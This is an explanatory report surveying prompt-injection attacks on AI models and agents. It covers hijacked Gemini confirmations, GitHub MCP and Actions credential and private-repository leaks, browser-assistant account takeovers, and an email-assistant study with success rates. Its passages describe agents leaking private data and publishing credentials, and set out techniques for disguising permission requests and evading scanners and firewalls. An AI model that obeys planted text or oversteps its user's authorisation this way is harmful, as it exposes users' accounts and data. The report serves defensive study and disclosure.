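User confirmation could have applied too. In its June statement, Google had said it required approval for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, and gave deleting a calendar event as its example. Miggo doesn't mention any request for approval before Gemini created the event. The new event disclosed private meetings to anyone who could open it, even though adding an event seems less dangerous than deleting one because the user can easily remove it.

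We don't know how many of Google's new defences were in place when Miggo ran its tests. Miggo's example mentions Saturday 19 July, which fits 2025, so the tests may have taken place that summer, while Google was still rolling out its classifiers. But Miggo says Google had already deployed a separate model to detect malicious prompts. Google had confirmed and mitigated the flaw by 19 January 2026, but Miggo doesn't say when or how.

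Miggo recommends that defenders track where data comes from as an assistant uses it. In a calendar, this could prevent Gemini from copying details of private events into an event that more people can read. This restriction would be easier to enforce than Ravia's broader idea of detecting scope violations, because the calendar already records who may see each event.

### Agreement to a hidden question

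Or Yair of SafeBreach, who wrote the Invitation paper with two co-authors, tested Gemini again after Google added new defences. He reported a new attack to Google on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement on the first one. Google confirmed the fix on 14 November 2025, and SafeBreach published his results on 3 June 2026.

On Android, Gemini can read out notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Anyone whose message triggers a notification can therefore get text to Gemini without installing anything on the phone. The victim only has to ask Gemini to read the notifications.

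Yair first used this to change what Gemini said. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake message from the victim's manager asking for research documents. The attacker has to know the manager's name for this to work. In another, the attacker needed no names, because Gemini attributed the fake message to the first real sender it found among the other notifications. SafeBreach expects people to use this feature mostly when they can't hold the phone, such as while driving, so they would be unlikely to check the screen.

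Using Gemini's tools was harder. When Yair tried the old technique of waiting for the user's thanks, Gemini refused every time. But the window opened when planted text made Gemini openly ask the user whether to open it and the user said yes. Yair inferred from his experiments that Google was checking whether the user's last reply made sense as permission, given Gemini's last output.

He then looked for ways to make Gemini ask for permission without the user noticing. In one version, Gemini asked in Chinese whether to open the window, then immediately asked a harmless question in English. A user who knew no Chinese would probably take the first part for a glitch and answer the second. In another, the question about the window appeared on the screen as the text of a link, which Gemini's voice function skipped. The user heard only an apology for an error and a question asking if they were still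 there. Yair also combined the two methods. Each time, the conversation contained Gemini's request for permission to open the window followed by the user's "yes", and Gemini opened it.

Voice assistants are well suited to this attack because they turn on the microphone after asking a question. It is natural for the user to answer a harmless question, so the attacker can plan for the reply.

The method restored most of the earlier effects, including control of home devices and streaming video through Zoom. For Zoom, Yair also had to get past new restrictions on web addresses. Gemini would not open addresses that Safe Browsing did not recognise as safe, or seemingly any address with extra data attached. But it followed redirects, so an ordinary website could qualify as safe by operating harmlessly for a while, then redirect the phone to Zoom. Yair simulated this step by making the test phone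 treat a local server as SafeBreach's website.

The restriction on extra data may have held. Stealing meeting titles and email subjects had relied on adding data to an address, and SafeBreach's list of results doesn't include either theft.

Yair also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its persistent memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages, neither of which delayed tool invocation had achieved. Google seemed to guard these long-term functions more strictly, but the apparent agreement was enough to unlock them. Because the memory belongs to the user's Google account, a false entry made through the phone could also affect Gemini on the user's computer or smart speaker.

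The Hacker News (2026) reports that SafeBreach listed no CVE for the flaw and that there is no evidence that anyone has used it in a real attack.

### How far user confirmation protects

Confirmation protects users when they see an accurate description of an action before it happens. In Google's example, Gemini lists the three events it is about to delete and waits for an answer. If Gemini had first shown Miggo's new event with its full description, a user who had asked only about a free Saturday would have had good reason to refuse.

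In Yair's attack, Gemini did ask the user a question, but the attacker controlled its wording and presentation. Google's check could detect a question and an answer in the conversation, but not which question the user had heard or understood.

Google could reduce this weakness by having ordinary software, rather than the model, request confirmation. The software would name the exact action in the user's language, on the screen or aloud, and accept an answer only to that request. Planted text might still cause the request to appear, but it could not change the wording. The user could still approve the action out of habit, a risk OpenAI also worried about when it considered frequent warnings about links.

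Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button for some actions, and a way to reverse an action, such as closing a window that Gemini has opened. They left the countdown out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, but they counted user confirmation, which also depends on the user's judgement. They expected an attacker to need AI processors and months of work to get past all their proposed defences together. Yair got past the confirmation check with ordinary language and trial and error, although he did not face all those defences together.

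Asking users to confirm sensitive actions doesn't help when Gemini's answer itself causes the harm. Reading out a false message from a manager isn't a sensitive action, so the user has nothing to approve. The victim then uploads the documents without further involvement from Gemini.

According to SafeBreach, Google fixed the notification attack by improving its injection classifier. SafeBreach doesn't mention any change to how Gemini asks for permission or interprets the answer. If Google changed only the classifier, a message reworded to get past it might still obtain a false agreement. SafeBreach reports no retest after 14 November 2025, so the evidence that the fix worked is Google's confirmation on that date.

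## A public comment that reaches private code through a GitHub connection

Programmers use the website GitHub to store code in repositories, which are project folders that can be public or private. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug or request a feature. People propose changes to the files through pull requests. Programmers now ask AI assistants to read the issues and write the changes, so a stranger can get text to a developer's assistant by filing an issue. The assistant can then leak private data by writing it where the stranger can read it, as Gemini did when it wrote private data in the calendar event in Miggo's attack.

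### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data sources. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, which offers tools for tasks such as listing issues or creating a pull request. Any application that supports the standard can connect to the server, pass it the model's requests and return the results to the model. GitHub publishes its own MCP server as an open-source tool separate from the GitHub platform, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The server works through the user's account, so an assistant connected to it can also open the user's private repositories. With MCP, a user can combine a model, an application and a server from three makers who may never have tested them together.

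### Invariant Labs' demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner published on 26 May 2025, describes an attack on such a combination. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories of personal projects. They connected GitHub's MCP server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application and used the Claude 4 Opus model.

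They then filed an issue on the game's public repository, which any stranger could have done. In it they praised the project, complained that few people had heard of its author and asked for a section about the author based on the author's other repositories. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, Claude read this one, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

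Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server by itself met all three of his conditions for data theft. The attacker didn't need a second connector or a server to receive the data.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure. The attack depends on this habit, or on a user who approves requests without reading them. Invariant Labs published the full conversation from its demonstration but no success rate.

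### A flaw without a faulty part

GitHub's server returned the issue because the assistant requested it, and gave the assistant access to the private repositories because the user's credentials allowed it. Claude Desktop carried out the calls under the user's approval policy. GitHub displayed the pull request to everyone because the repository was public. Claude's actions are the hardest to defend, but the owner could have filed the same issue as a genuine request. An assistant that never acted on requests in issues would be little help in working through them.

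Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, in which planted text leads an assistant through a harmful sequence of tool calls. The tools can be genuine and work correctly, unlike in a tool-poisoning attack, where the attacker has tampered with a tool.

Invariant Labs opens by announcing a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server", but later says that the server's code is not at fault and that changes on GitHub's side alone cannot solve the problem. The later description fits the demonstration better. The company quotes no response from GitHub and mentions no private report, CVE or fix. GitHub doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the demonstration.

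### Who should have prevented it

Anthropic, which makes Claude, could have trained it to be more suspicious of a stranger's request to publish private material. Invariant Labs says relatively simple injections worked on a recent model with extensive safety training. But general training cannot teach a model which of a user's projects are confidential, so Invariant Labs also wants protection in the system around the model.

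GitHub built a single connector that could read strangers' issues, open private repositories and publish changes. GitHub also knows who wrote each issue and which repositories are private, so it could require separate permission before an assistant that has opened a private repository writes to a public one. In GitHub's defence, its server receives valid requests from the user's account, but not the conversation that led to them. Requiring permission also wouldn't stop an assistant with an email connector from emailing the same material.

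Claude Desktop was better placed to intervene because every tool call passed through it. It could have blocked access to private repositories once the assistant had read a public issue. Applying a rule like this to every MCP server is harder, because the application's maker would need to know which tools return text written by strangers and which ones publish what they receive.

The user could have prevented this theft by giving the assistant less access. In the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter called losvedir argued that people should expect a model to do anything its credentials permit. GitHub lets users create access tokens, a kind of password for programs, that work for only one repository. A token limited to the Pac-Man game would have kept Claude out of the user's private repositories whatever it did. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection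 vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can also avoid the attack by checking each action carefully. But people connect an assistant to save work, and they may not realise that instructions in a public bug report can lead it to their private files.

The limited token was the most reliable protection, but only for users who understood the danger. The application's maker bears more responsibility because it could have protected the other users too. Anthropic also made the application used in this demonstration.

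### GitLost: the same leak without a user's question

In 2026 researchers found a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system GitHub built itself. A team describes a routine task in ordinary language, and an AI agent carries it out whenever a chosen event occurs. GitHub says these workflows include guardrails for sandboxing, permissions, control and review.

*GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes an attack by the security company Noma on one such workflow. The workflow ran when someone assigned an issue. Its agent replied in a public comment and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent copied the introductory files from a public and a private repository into a public comment.

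GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but Levi tried several variations and found that adding one ordinary word made the model reframe its answer instead of refusing. Both repositories belonged to Noma's test setup, and the attack requires a workflow that can read private repositories and post in public. The team that configures the workflow therefore shares responsibility with GitHub, but GitHub has less reason than in Invariant's case to blame a combination it didn't create. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Noma disclosed the attack to GitHub before describing it publicly, but that doesn't show that GitHub had fixed it.

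An earlier attack, RoguePilot, used an issue to steer Copilot in GitHub Codespaces, an online programming environment. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that hidden text in the description could make Copilot leak a token that might let an attacker take over the repository. Orca Security found the flaw, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched it by the time the article appeared in February 2026.

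### Comment and Control: credentials in a public reply

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three coding agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated tasks. These agents need credentials, such as a key for the model they use and a token for the repository. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how he got the agents to publish these credentials on GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the attack beyond the first product.

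Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, and Claude ran commands that revealed its credentials, then reported the result as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its key in a comment after the researchers added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue. Both agents started automatically. GitHub's Copilot Agent started only after someone assigned it the issue, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

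Copilot had three additional defences. The first removed credentials from the environment where Copilot ran commands, but Copilot could still read them from other programs on the same machine. The second scanned files for credentials before Copilot published them, but missed credentials that Copilot had encoded. The third was a firewall that restricted network connections to an allow list, but the list included GitHub, so Copilot could publish the encoded file there.

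Guan points out that GitHub Actions by default withholds such credentials from pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository. The pull-request attack therefore threatens repositories whose maintainers have chosen to make credentials available. Guan says such repositories exist but doesn't estimate how many.

The vendors' responses, as Guan and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* report them, were as follows.

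| Product | Bounty | Vendor's response by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 on the CVSS scale, blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Google added protective instructions for the model |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the problem an architectural limitation |

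GitHub told Guan it was exploring further restrictions on access to credentials. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* adds that GitHub's March 2026 plans for Actions included credentials with narrower uses and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported on 15 April that none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Guan objected because some users keep these tools set to a specific older version and, without an advisory, might never learn that they need to update.

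The fixes were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Claude still worked in principle with different instructions, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass since then. He said Google's new instructions left Gemini with the same tools. In its documentation, Anthropic advises using its reviewer only on trusted pull requests, which excludes many of the outside contributions that most need a security review.

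### Several rounds of repairs to Claude Code

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), one part of an agent's software could approve a command because it looked safe, while another part published the output by default. Meged said neither decision was wrong by itself.

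Anthropic repeatedly paid bounties and fixed the flaws he reported, but he kept finding new ways around the fixes. Each fix closed the specific hole, so he doesn't call them careless. He argues instead that paying for each bypass separately made the underlying problem look solved. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.

Some of the faults were more conventional. Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured, and Google's advisory gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10. In Codex, one stage of a workflow could leave a file that a later stage trusted. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that the vendors had issued fixes, but that Novee had found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. When a vendor fixes its own workflow, copies maintained by other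 organisations may not change.

### What the proposed repairs cost

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an assistant to one repository per session. In its demonstration, this would have stopped Claude from opening the private repositories after it had read the issues on the Pac-Man game, without any software having to detect the planted instructions. Invariant Labs says the assistant keeps its full functionality within the permitted boundary. But a developer who renames a function in a shared library may need to update ten projects that use it, and would have to start a separate session for each one and explain the change again.

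A looser rule could let the assistant work across private repositories but stop it from writing to public ones afterwards. The developer could then update all ten projects together if they were private, but couldn't publish a fix based on private code in the same session. Neither rule would have stopped Comment and Control, because the credentials were already on the machine running the agent. The one-repository rule also covers only GitHub tools, so an assistant with access to a mailbox could still copy an email into a public pull request. Invariant Labs presents that rule as an example for its own product, Guardrails.

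A token limited to one repository gives similar protection without extra software. The user must set up access for each project, though, and Invariant Labs considers such permissions too rigid for many agents. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and credentials its task requires. A review agent that cannot run commands couldn't have exposed its credentials as Claude did, but it also couldn't run the project's tests. Blocking individual commands leaves the agent more useful, but Guan says another command could retrieve the credentials that Anthropic's fix was meant to protect.

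Noma recommends restricting what an agent can post publicly. A maintainer who had to approve every reply could have noticed the private file in the GitLost attack, but contributors would have to wait for answers the workflow was supposed to automate. Requiring approval before the agent starts helps less when the instructions are hidden. In the Copilot attack, the person who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request, and a maintainer would have seen the same page. To make that approval useful, GitHub would have to show the maintainer the hidden text or remove it before the agent reads the issue.

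## Web pages that steer a browser assistant, and a repair that was incomplete at publication

An assistant built into a web browser can reach a user's accounts without a connector. It can open any site where the user is already logged in, read the page and click on it as the user would. A comment on one site can therefore send the assistant to a different site, whereas in the GitHub attacks a stranger's comment led an assistant from a public project to private ones on the same site.

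Since 1995, browsers have defended against programs that try this with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one page from reading data on a page with a different origin. Two pages share an origin only if their addresses have the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read a bank statement open in another. The policy doesn't stop users from copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another, because they presumably intend to share it.

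A browser assistant can read something on one site and type it into another. The same-origin policy is aimed at scripts, so it doesn't prevent this. After testing seven browser assistants, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) concluded in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in several of them the policy is now only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

### A Reddit comment that could take over an account

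On 20 August 2025 the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet, a competing browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Artem Chaikin, a Brave security engineer, found the flaw while Brave was comparing Comet with its plans for its own assistant, Leo.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, demonstrates the attack on a Reddit post. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When the user clicked Comet's button to summarise the page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions.

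The assistant first opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address. It then used the email address to start a new login through a variant of Perplexity's URL where the existing login did not count. Perplexity emailed a one-time password. The assistant opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, read the password, and posted both the password and the email address in a reply to the original comment. Anyone reading the thread could then have used them to take over the Perplexity account.

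The user did nothing after asking for the summary. The assistant visited three sites, but the same-origin policy didn't apply because no script on one site tried to read another. The assistant sent the data out in an ordinary Reddit reply, much as Claude had published private details in a GitHub pull request. One-time passwords usually expire quickly, so an attacker would have had to watch the thread to use one in time. Chaikin and Sahib infer from Comet's full user privileges that banks, company systems and cloud storage are also at risk, but their demonstration took only the address and the password.

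One of Brave's recommendations was to keep a browser's more powerful assistant separate from everyday browsing, so that a request to summarise a Reddit thread gives no access to email. This would have prevented the theft even if the browser didn't recognise the planted text. Brave co-author Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of the company's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

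### Report, repair and retest

Brave's post gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test finds that the flaw appears to be fixed |
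| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Later, undated | Brave adds that Perplexity has not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reports it again |

Perplexity made a first fix two days after the report. Brave doesn't quote the company, say what the company changed, or say which version of Comet the researchers tested. Customers could have learned little about Comet's safety from Perplexity's own publications. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists research by Perplexity on resisting prompt injection, but no documented safety evaluation of Comet and no documented third-party testing.

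The 13 August result and the later note can both be correct. Perplexity may have blocked the original comment but not a reworded one. The attack may have worked only some of the time and failed by chance that day, or Perplexity may have changed Comet afterwards. Brave's phrase "the kind of attack described here" fits all three explanations.

One successful attack in Brave's retest of 28 July was enough to show that the fix was incomplete, but the failed attacks of 13 August could not show that the next fix was complete. An attack that still works one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time, and Brave doesn't say how many attempts it made. Its results also covered only the attacks it tried and Comet as it was that day. Brave was therefore right to write only that the flaw "appears to be patched".

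### Moving data between sites in other browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, on the latest stable versions. They completed a theft on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page displayed a page from another site in a frame and contained an instruction to include the frame's content in any summary and enter the summary into a form. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas did both, and the form sent the framed content to the attacker.

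In this version, the framed site must allow other sites to display it and have fairly loose cookie settings. The attack can also work in reverse, with a malicious advertisement taking data from the page around it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions, but the researchers did not complete the theft on them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner rated the assistants in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox as safer, mainly because they could do less. Microsoft partly funded the study, but this explanation for Edge's rating doesn't depend on trusting the researchers' judgement of Microsoft. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, OpenAI and Perplexity declined their report and Anthropic did not respond. The researchers write that OpenAI declined it because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. Their published demonstration on Atlas seems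 to meet that objection, so perhaps they completed it after sending the report.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often such transfers succeed. They built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, such as banks and mailboxes, and five kinds where strangers can post or collect text. The assistant did a task on a private site, then a harmless task on a site with planted instructions to write the private data there. The researchers counted a run only if the data written matched the attacker's target exactly.

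They ran Comet and Atlas by hand, only three times for each of the 50 pairings. Atlas transferred the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet did so in roughly 60 to 67 per cent, depending on the model behind it. Atlas wrote the data into imitation Google Forms in 29 of 30 runs but into imitation GitHub pages in only 12 of 30. An attacker can own a form, and the user has asked the assistant to fill it in. The test is easier than Brave's in one respect, because the private data was already in the assistant's history and the assistant didn't have to fetch it.

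Some data moved between sites without an attacker. When a page from one site appeared in a frame on another and the user asked for a summary to be written in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied data from the framed page to the outer site every time. Wang and colleagues saw no such transfers when BrowserOS visited the two sites in turn without planted text.

Their remedy is to label everything the assistant reads with its origin, carry those labels over to whatever the assistant writes, and ask the user before labelled data enters a page from another origin. Adding this to BrowserOS stopped all the transfers in their test and slowed the browser by about 2 to 6 per cent. The browser itself raises the warning, so it should be harder to disguise with planted text than the question Yair made Gemini ask. But the browser would also warn a user who had just told the assistant to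 copy flight times from an airline's site into a web calendar.

The security company LayerX showed another way to get data from a logged-in site, which it called BioShocking. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported it on 24 June 2026. A web page sets a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the user has to ask the assistant to play. Once the assistant has accepted the game's rules, the last step sends it to the user's GitHub repository to copy login credentials and hand them over to win. LayerX reports that the attack worked on all six products it tried, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension for Chrome. It used a prepared file of credentials and gives no success rates, but the tests show that an assistant can treat a real account as part of a game.

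### Claude for Chrome: an unchanged handler

Anthropic announced its Chrome extension as an invite-only preview on 26 August 2025, six days after Brave's publication. Two days before the announcement, Willison had written that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed", as he recalls in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025). He credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

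Several of the extension's later flaws concerned who could give Claude instructions. In March 2026, The Hacker News reported ShadowPrompt, a flaw found by Koi Security that let any website send Claude a request as if the user had typed it. The user only had to visit the page. According to BeyondMachines, the flaw affected versions before 1.0.41, which was released on 15 January 2026.

Then LayerX found that another browser extension could send Claude commands through the claude.ai website, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April, and Anthropic released version 1.0.70 in response, according to Shrivastava in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*. LayerX found that this first fix was incomplete. In May, Anthropic narrowed the route so that outside callers could no longer send any text they liked and could only start one of nine tasks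 whose wording Anthropic had written.

In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that other extensions could still start those tasks. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. A click on an element on claude.ai starts a task, but Claude's extension did not check whether a person or a script had made the click. TechRadar credits Ax Sharma with the finding.

By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. With a setting called "Act without asking", Claude proceeds without approval. Manifold scores the flaw 7.7 under the default setting and 9.6 under "Act without asking". The Hacker News, which gives the fullest account, describes Claude reading the mail but not how the mail would reach the attacker. Manifold classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the text Claude follows is Anthropic's own. The attack is more like the links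 that made Copilot run a request, except that the attacker can only choose from a fixed list and must first get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser.

Manifold tested version 1.0.72 and reported the click flaw on 21 May 2026. It also reported that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could switch off approval, although only Claude's extension could set it. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them. It said it was already tracking the click flaw under the ClaudeBleed report, which it described as open "pending a complete fix". It dismissed the second report because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had chosen to run unattended, which is a fair reason to treat that fault as less urgent. Its explanation for closing the first report became harder to accept when it marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June without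 changing the code Manifold had identified.

On 7 July Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with 1.0.72 and found the relevant code identical. The Hacker News also unpacked 1.0.80 and confirmed both faults, with no patch as of 14 July. This is firmer evidence than Brave could get about Comet, because anyone can download Claude's extension and see whether the code that accepts the click includes the missing check, regardless of how the model behaves in a particular test. Brave could only repeat its attack and watch the result.

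Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* notes that version 1.0.81 came out on 16 July but does not establish whether it fixed the fault. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic had taken the extension out of beta for all paid plans by 27 August. That announcement promised defences against prompt injection, but these would not necessarily stop a forged click.

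### Extensions that control five assistants

In September 2026 Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, which applied a similar idea to five products. A malicious extension with permissions like an ad blocker's could insert code into a web page that the assistant's maker trusted, and give the assistant orders from there. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) describes a test on Comet in which the assistant opened the victim's mail, summarised it and sent the summary to an address Weizman had chosen. The extension got in through a Perplexity test site that had weaker protection than the main one.

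The table gives the vendors' responses to the 2026 findings.

| Finding | Version tested | Vendor's response | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft between sites on Atlas (Roesner and Kohlbrenner) | Latest stable version, January–February 2026 | OpenAI declined the report | No fix reported |
| BioShocking (LayerX) | Not given | Perplexity closed or ignored the report; makers of three smaller browsers did not respond | Fixed in Atlas; Anthropic's patch failed |
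| Forged click in Claude for Chrome (Manifold) | 1.0.72, then 1.0.80 | Anthropic closed the report | Unfixed on 14 July 2026 |
| BragJack (Weizman) | Not given | Bounties of $7,000 each from Google and Perplexity, $5,000 from Microsoft, $900 from Opera and $600 from Anthropic | Fixed in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 and Edge 150.0.4078.48 |

Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* describes all five BragJack flaws as fixed, but does not give the version numbers that contain the fixes for Comet, Opera Neon or Claude. The article is also the source for the separate bounties.

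On 4 November 2026 Weizman published *ThisBash Escape*, about another attack that began with an extension controlling claude.ai. He describes using Claude's Dispatch feature to run code through the Claude Desktop application, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic was retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features still let the website direct an agent on the user's machine.

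## Tests across many email assistants

A demonstration like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak shows that an attack can work on one product, but not how many other assistants would follow instructions in a similar email or how many emails an attacker would have to send. To study these questions, researchers have attacked dozens of published email assistants with one method, invited the public to attack a simulated assistant, and measured how often an assistant's search retrieves planted text.

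### 63 applications and one kind of email

In 2026 a research team tested 63 applications that connect a language model to a mailbox. The team consulted some of its sources on 20 August 2026, so it finished the latest version of its paper on that day or later.

The team searched GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and programs, and found 104 candidate applications after removing duplicates. It kept those that had a working connection to a mailbox and could complete the test task in a trial account. To check that these were not mostly abandoned demos, it looked for an official website and a history of numbered releases. Fifty applications had both, 12 had one of the two, and one had neither. On GitHub, 41 of them had at least 1,000 stars, which are bookmarks from other users. The team treats stars as a sign of visibility, not of how many people use a program.

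This method favours software that anyone can download. The team installed each application itself and ran it with six different models, which no outsider can do with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Downloadable applications may also lack the defences that EchoLeak had to get past. The results are therefore good evidence about openly published email assistants but weaker evidence about large hosted ones.

The attacker's email makes a false claim about the state of the mailbox, and the assistant treats the attacker's action as upkeep it must do before it can finish the user's task. Most earlier injections tell the assistant to drop the user's task and do something else, which openly conflicts with its instructions. In this attack, the action appears to serve the user's task. The team blames the software around the model for not checking such claims against the mail server, which holds the true state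 of the mailbox.

### The controlled trials

Before attacking the published applications, the team built test assistants from four popular programming frameworks and the same six models. It gave the attacker four aims: steal private mail, send a phishing email to one of the user's contacts, give the user a false answer, and delete emails or fill the mailbox with drafts. Another language model wrote five emails for each combination of aim and model. The team tried each of these 120 emails on all four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials.

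The team counted a trial as a hijack only if it could observe the result. In theft trials, the private email had to arrive in the attacker's account, and in clutter trials, at least ten new drafts had to appear. If an assistant started the attacker's task but didn't finish it, the team counted the attack as a failure.

The attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials, an attack success rate of 73.54 per cent. The model made a considerable difference:

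| Model | Successful hijacks out of 80 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68 | 85.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 66 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 63 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 57.5% |

Four older kinds of injection succeeded in 5 to 8 per cent of trials under the same conditions. The best automated method the team compared reached 33 per cent. When the team removed the false claim about the mailbox from its own emails, their success rate fell to 23 per cent, so the claim accounts for most of their success.

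The team puts the true rate between 69 and 77 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 480 trials as independent. The trials used only 120 different emails, and an email that works on one framework is likely to work on another.

The usual safeguards accounted for few of the 127 failed attacks. The assistant refused outright in 16 and asked for confirmation or further permission in 12. In 48 cases, the model ignored or doubted the claim about the mailbox, or accepted it but not the proposed remedy. Most of the rest failed because the assistant made a mistake, lacked a tool or did something that did not meet the team's definition of a successful attack.

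### Fewer than two attempts on average

The team tested the 63 published applications only for theft of private mail. It used invented emails and its own accounts, and counted the attempts needed before the first success.

The team first connected every application to Gmail and ran each with all six models, which gave 378 combinations. The attack worked on every combination, after an average of 1.84 attempts. The team then used only GPT-5.2 and tested each application with the email services it supported, out of ten, which gave 492 combinations. The attack again worked on all of them, after an average of 1.89 attempts.

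The team adds these up to 870 cases, but the 63 applications running GPT-5.2 on Gmail appear in both sets with the same number of attempts, so there were probably 807 different combinations. These all use the same 63 applications, and a weakness in one application could recur with every model and email service.

Another caveat to the 100 per cent hijack rate is that the team kept trying until it succeeded. The 378 successes on Gmail took 696 attempts, so a single email worked about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for emails with the same aim in the controlled trials. The published applications thus seem to have resisted individual emails somewhat better than the team's own assistants, but their users are still at risk because an attacker can easily send another email.

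Of the 63 applications, 57 could act on the mailbox without asking the user each time. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations. Confirmation limits what an attacker can do, but it doesn't stop the assistant from giving a false answer, such as the forged message that Gemini read out.

### What the vendors were told

The team reported the weakness to the makers of the 63 applications and the four frameworks. By the time of the paper's latest version, 22 of these 67 vendors had formally acknowledged the risk, and the reports had led to 16 CVEs. The 22 included all four framework makers but only 18 of the 63 application makers. That low share may reflect how small projects handle security reports more than it reflects the flaw.

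None of the acknowledged flaws had a fix when the team published, so the team withheld the names of the applications and the CVE numbers. This protects the applications' users, but it also means that no one can check an individual result or find out whether their own assistant is on the list.

The team also built a defence that verifies claims about the mailbox with the mail server, then checks that the proposed action suits the user's request. No attack succeeded in 480 trials with this defence, whereas instructions to be careful with outside text had barely reduced the success rate. But the team designed its check for this one attack, and it would not stop an email like EchoLeak's, which made no claim about the mailbox.

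### Microsoft's public challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge run by Microsoft that drew on many people, who could think of attacks that one team with one method might miss. Participants sent emails to a simulated email assistant and won if they made it use a tool without the user's authorisation. They could see an attempt fail, change the email and try again.

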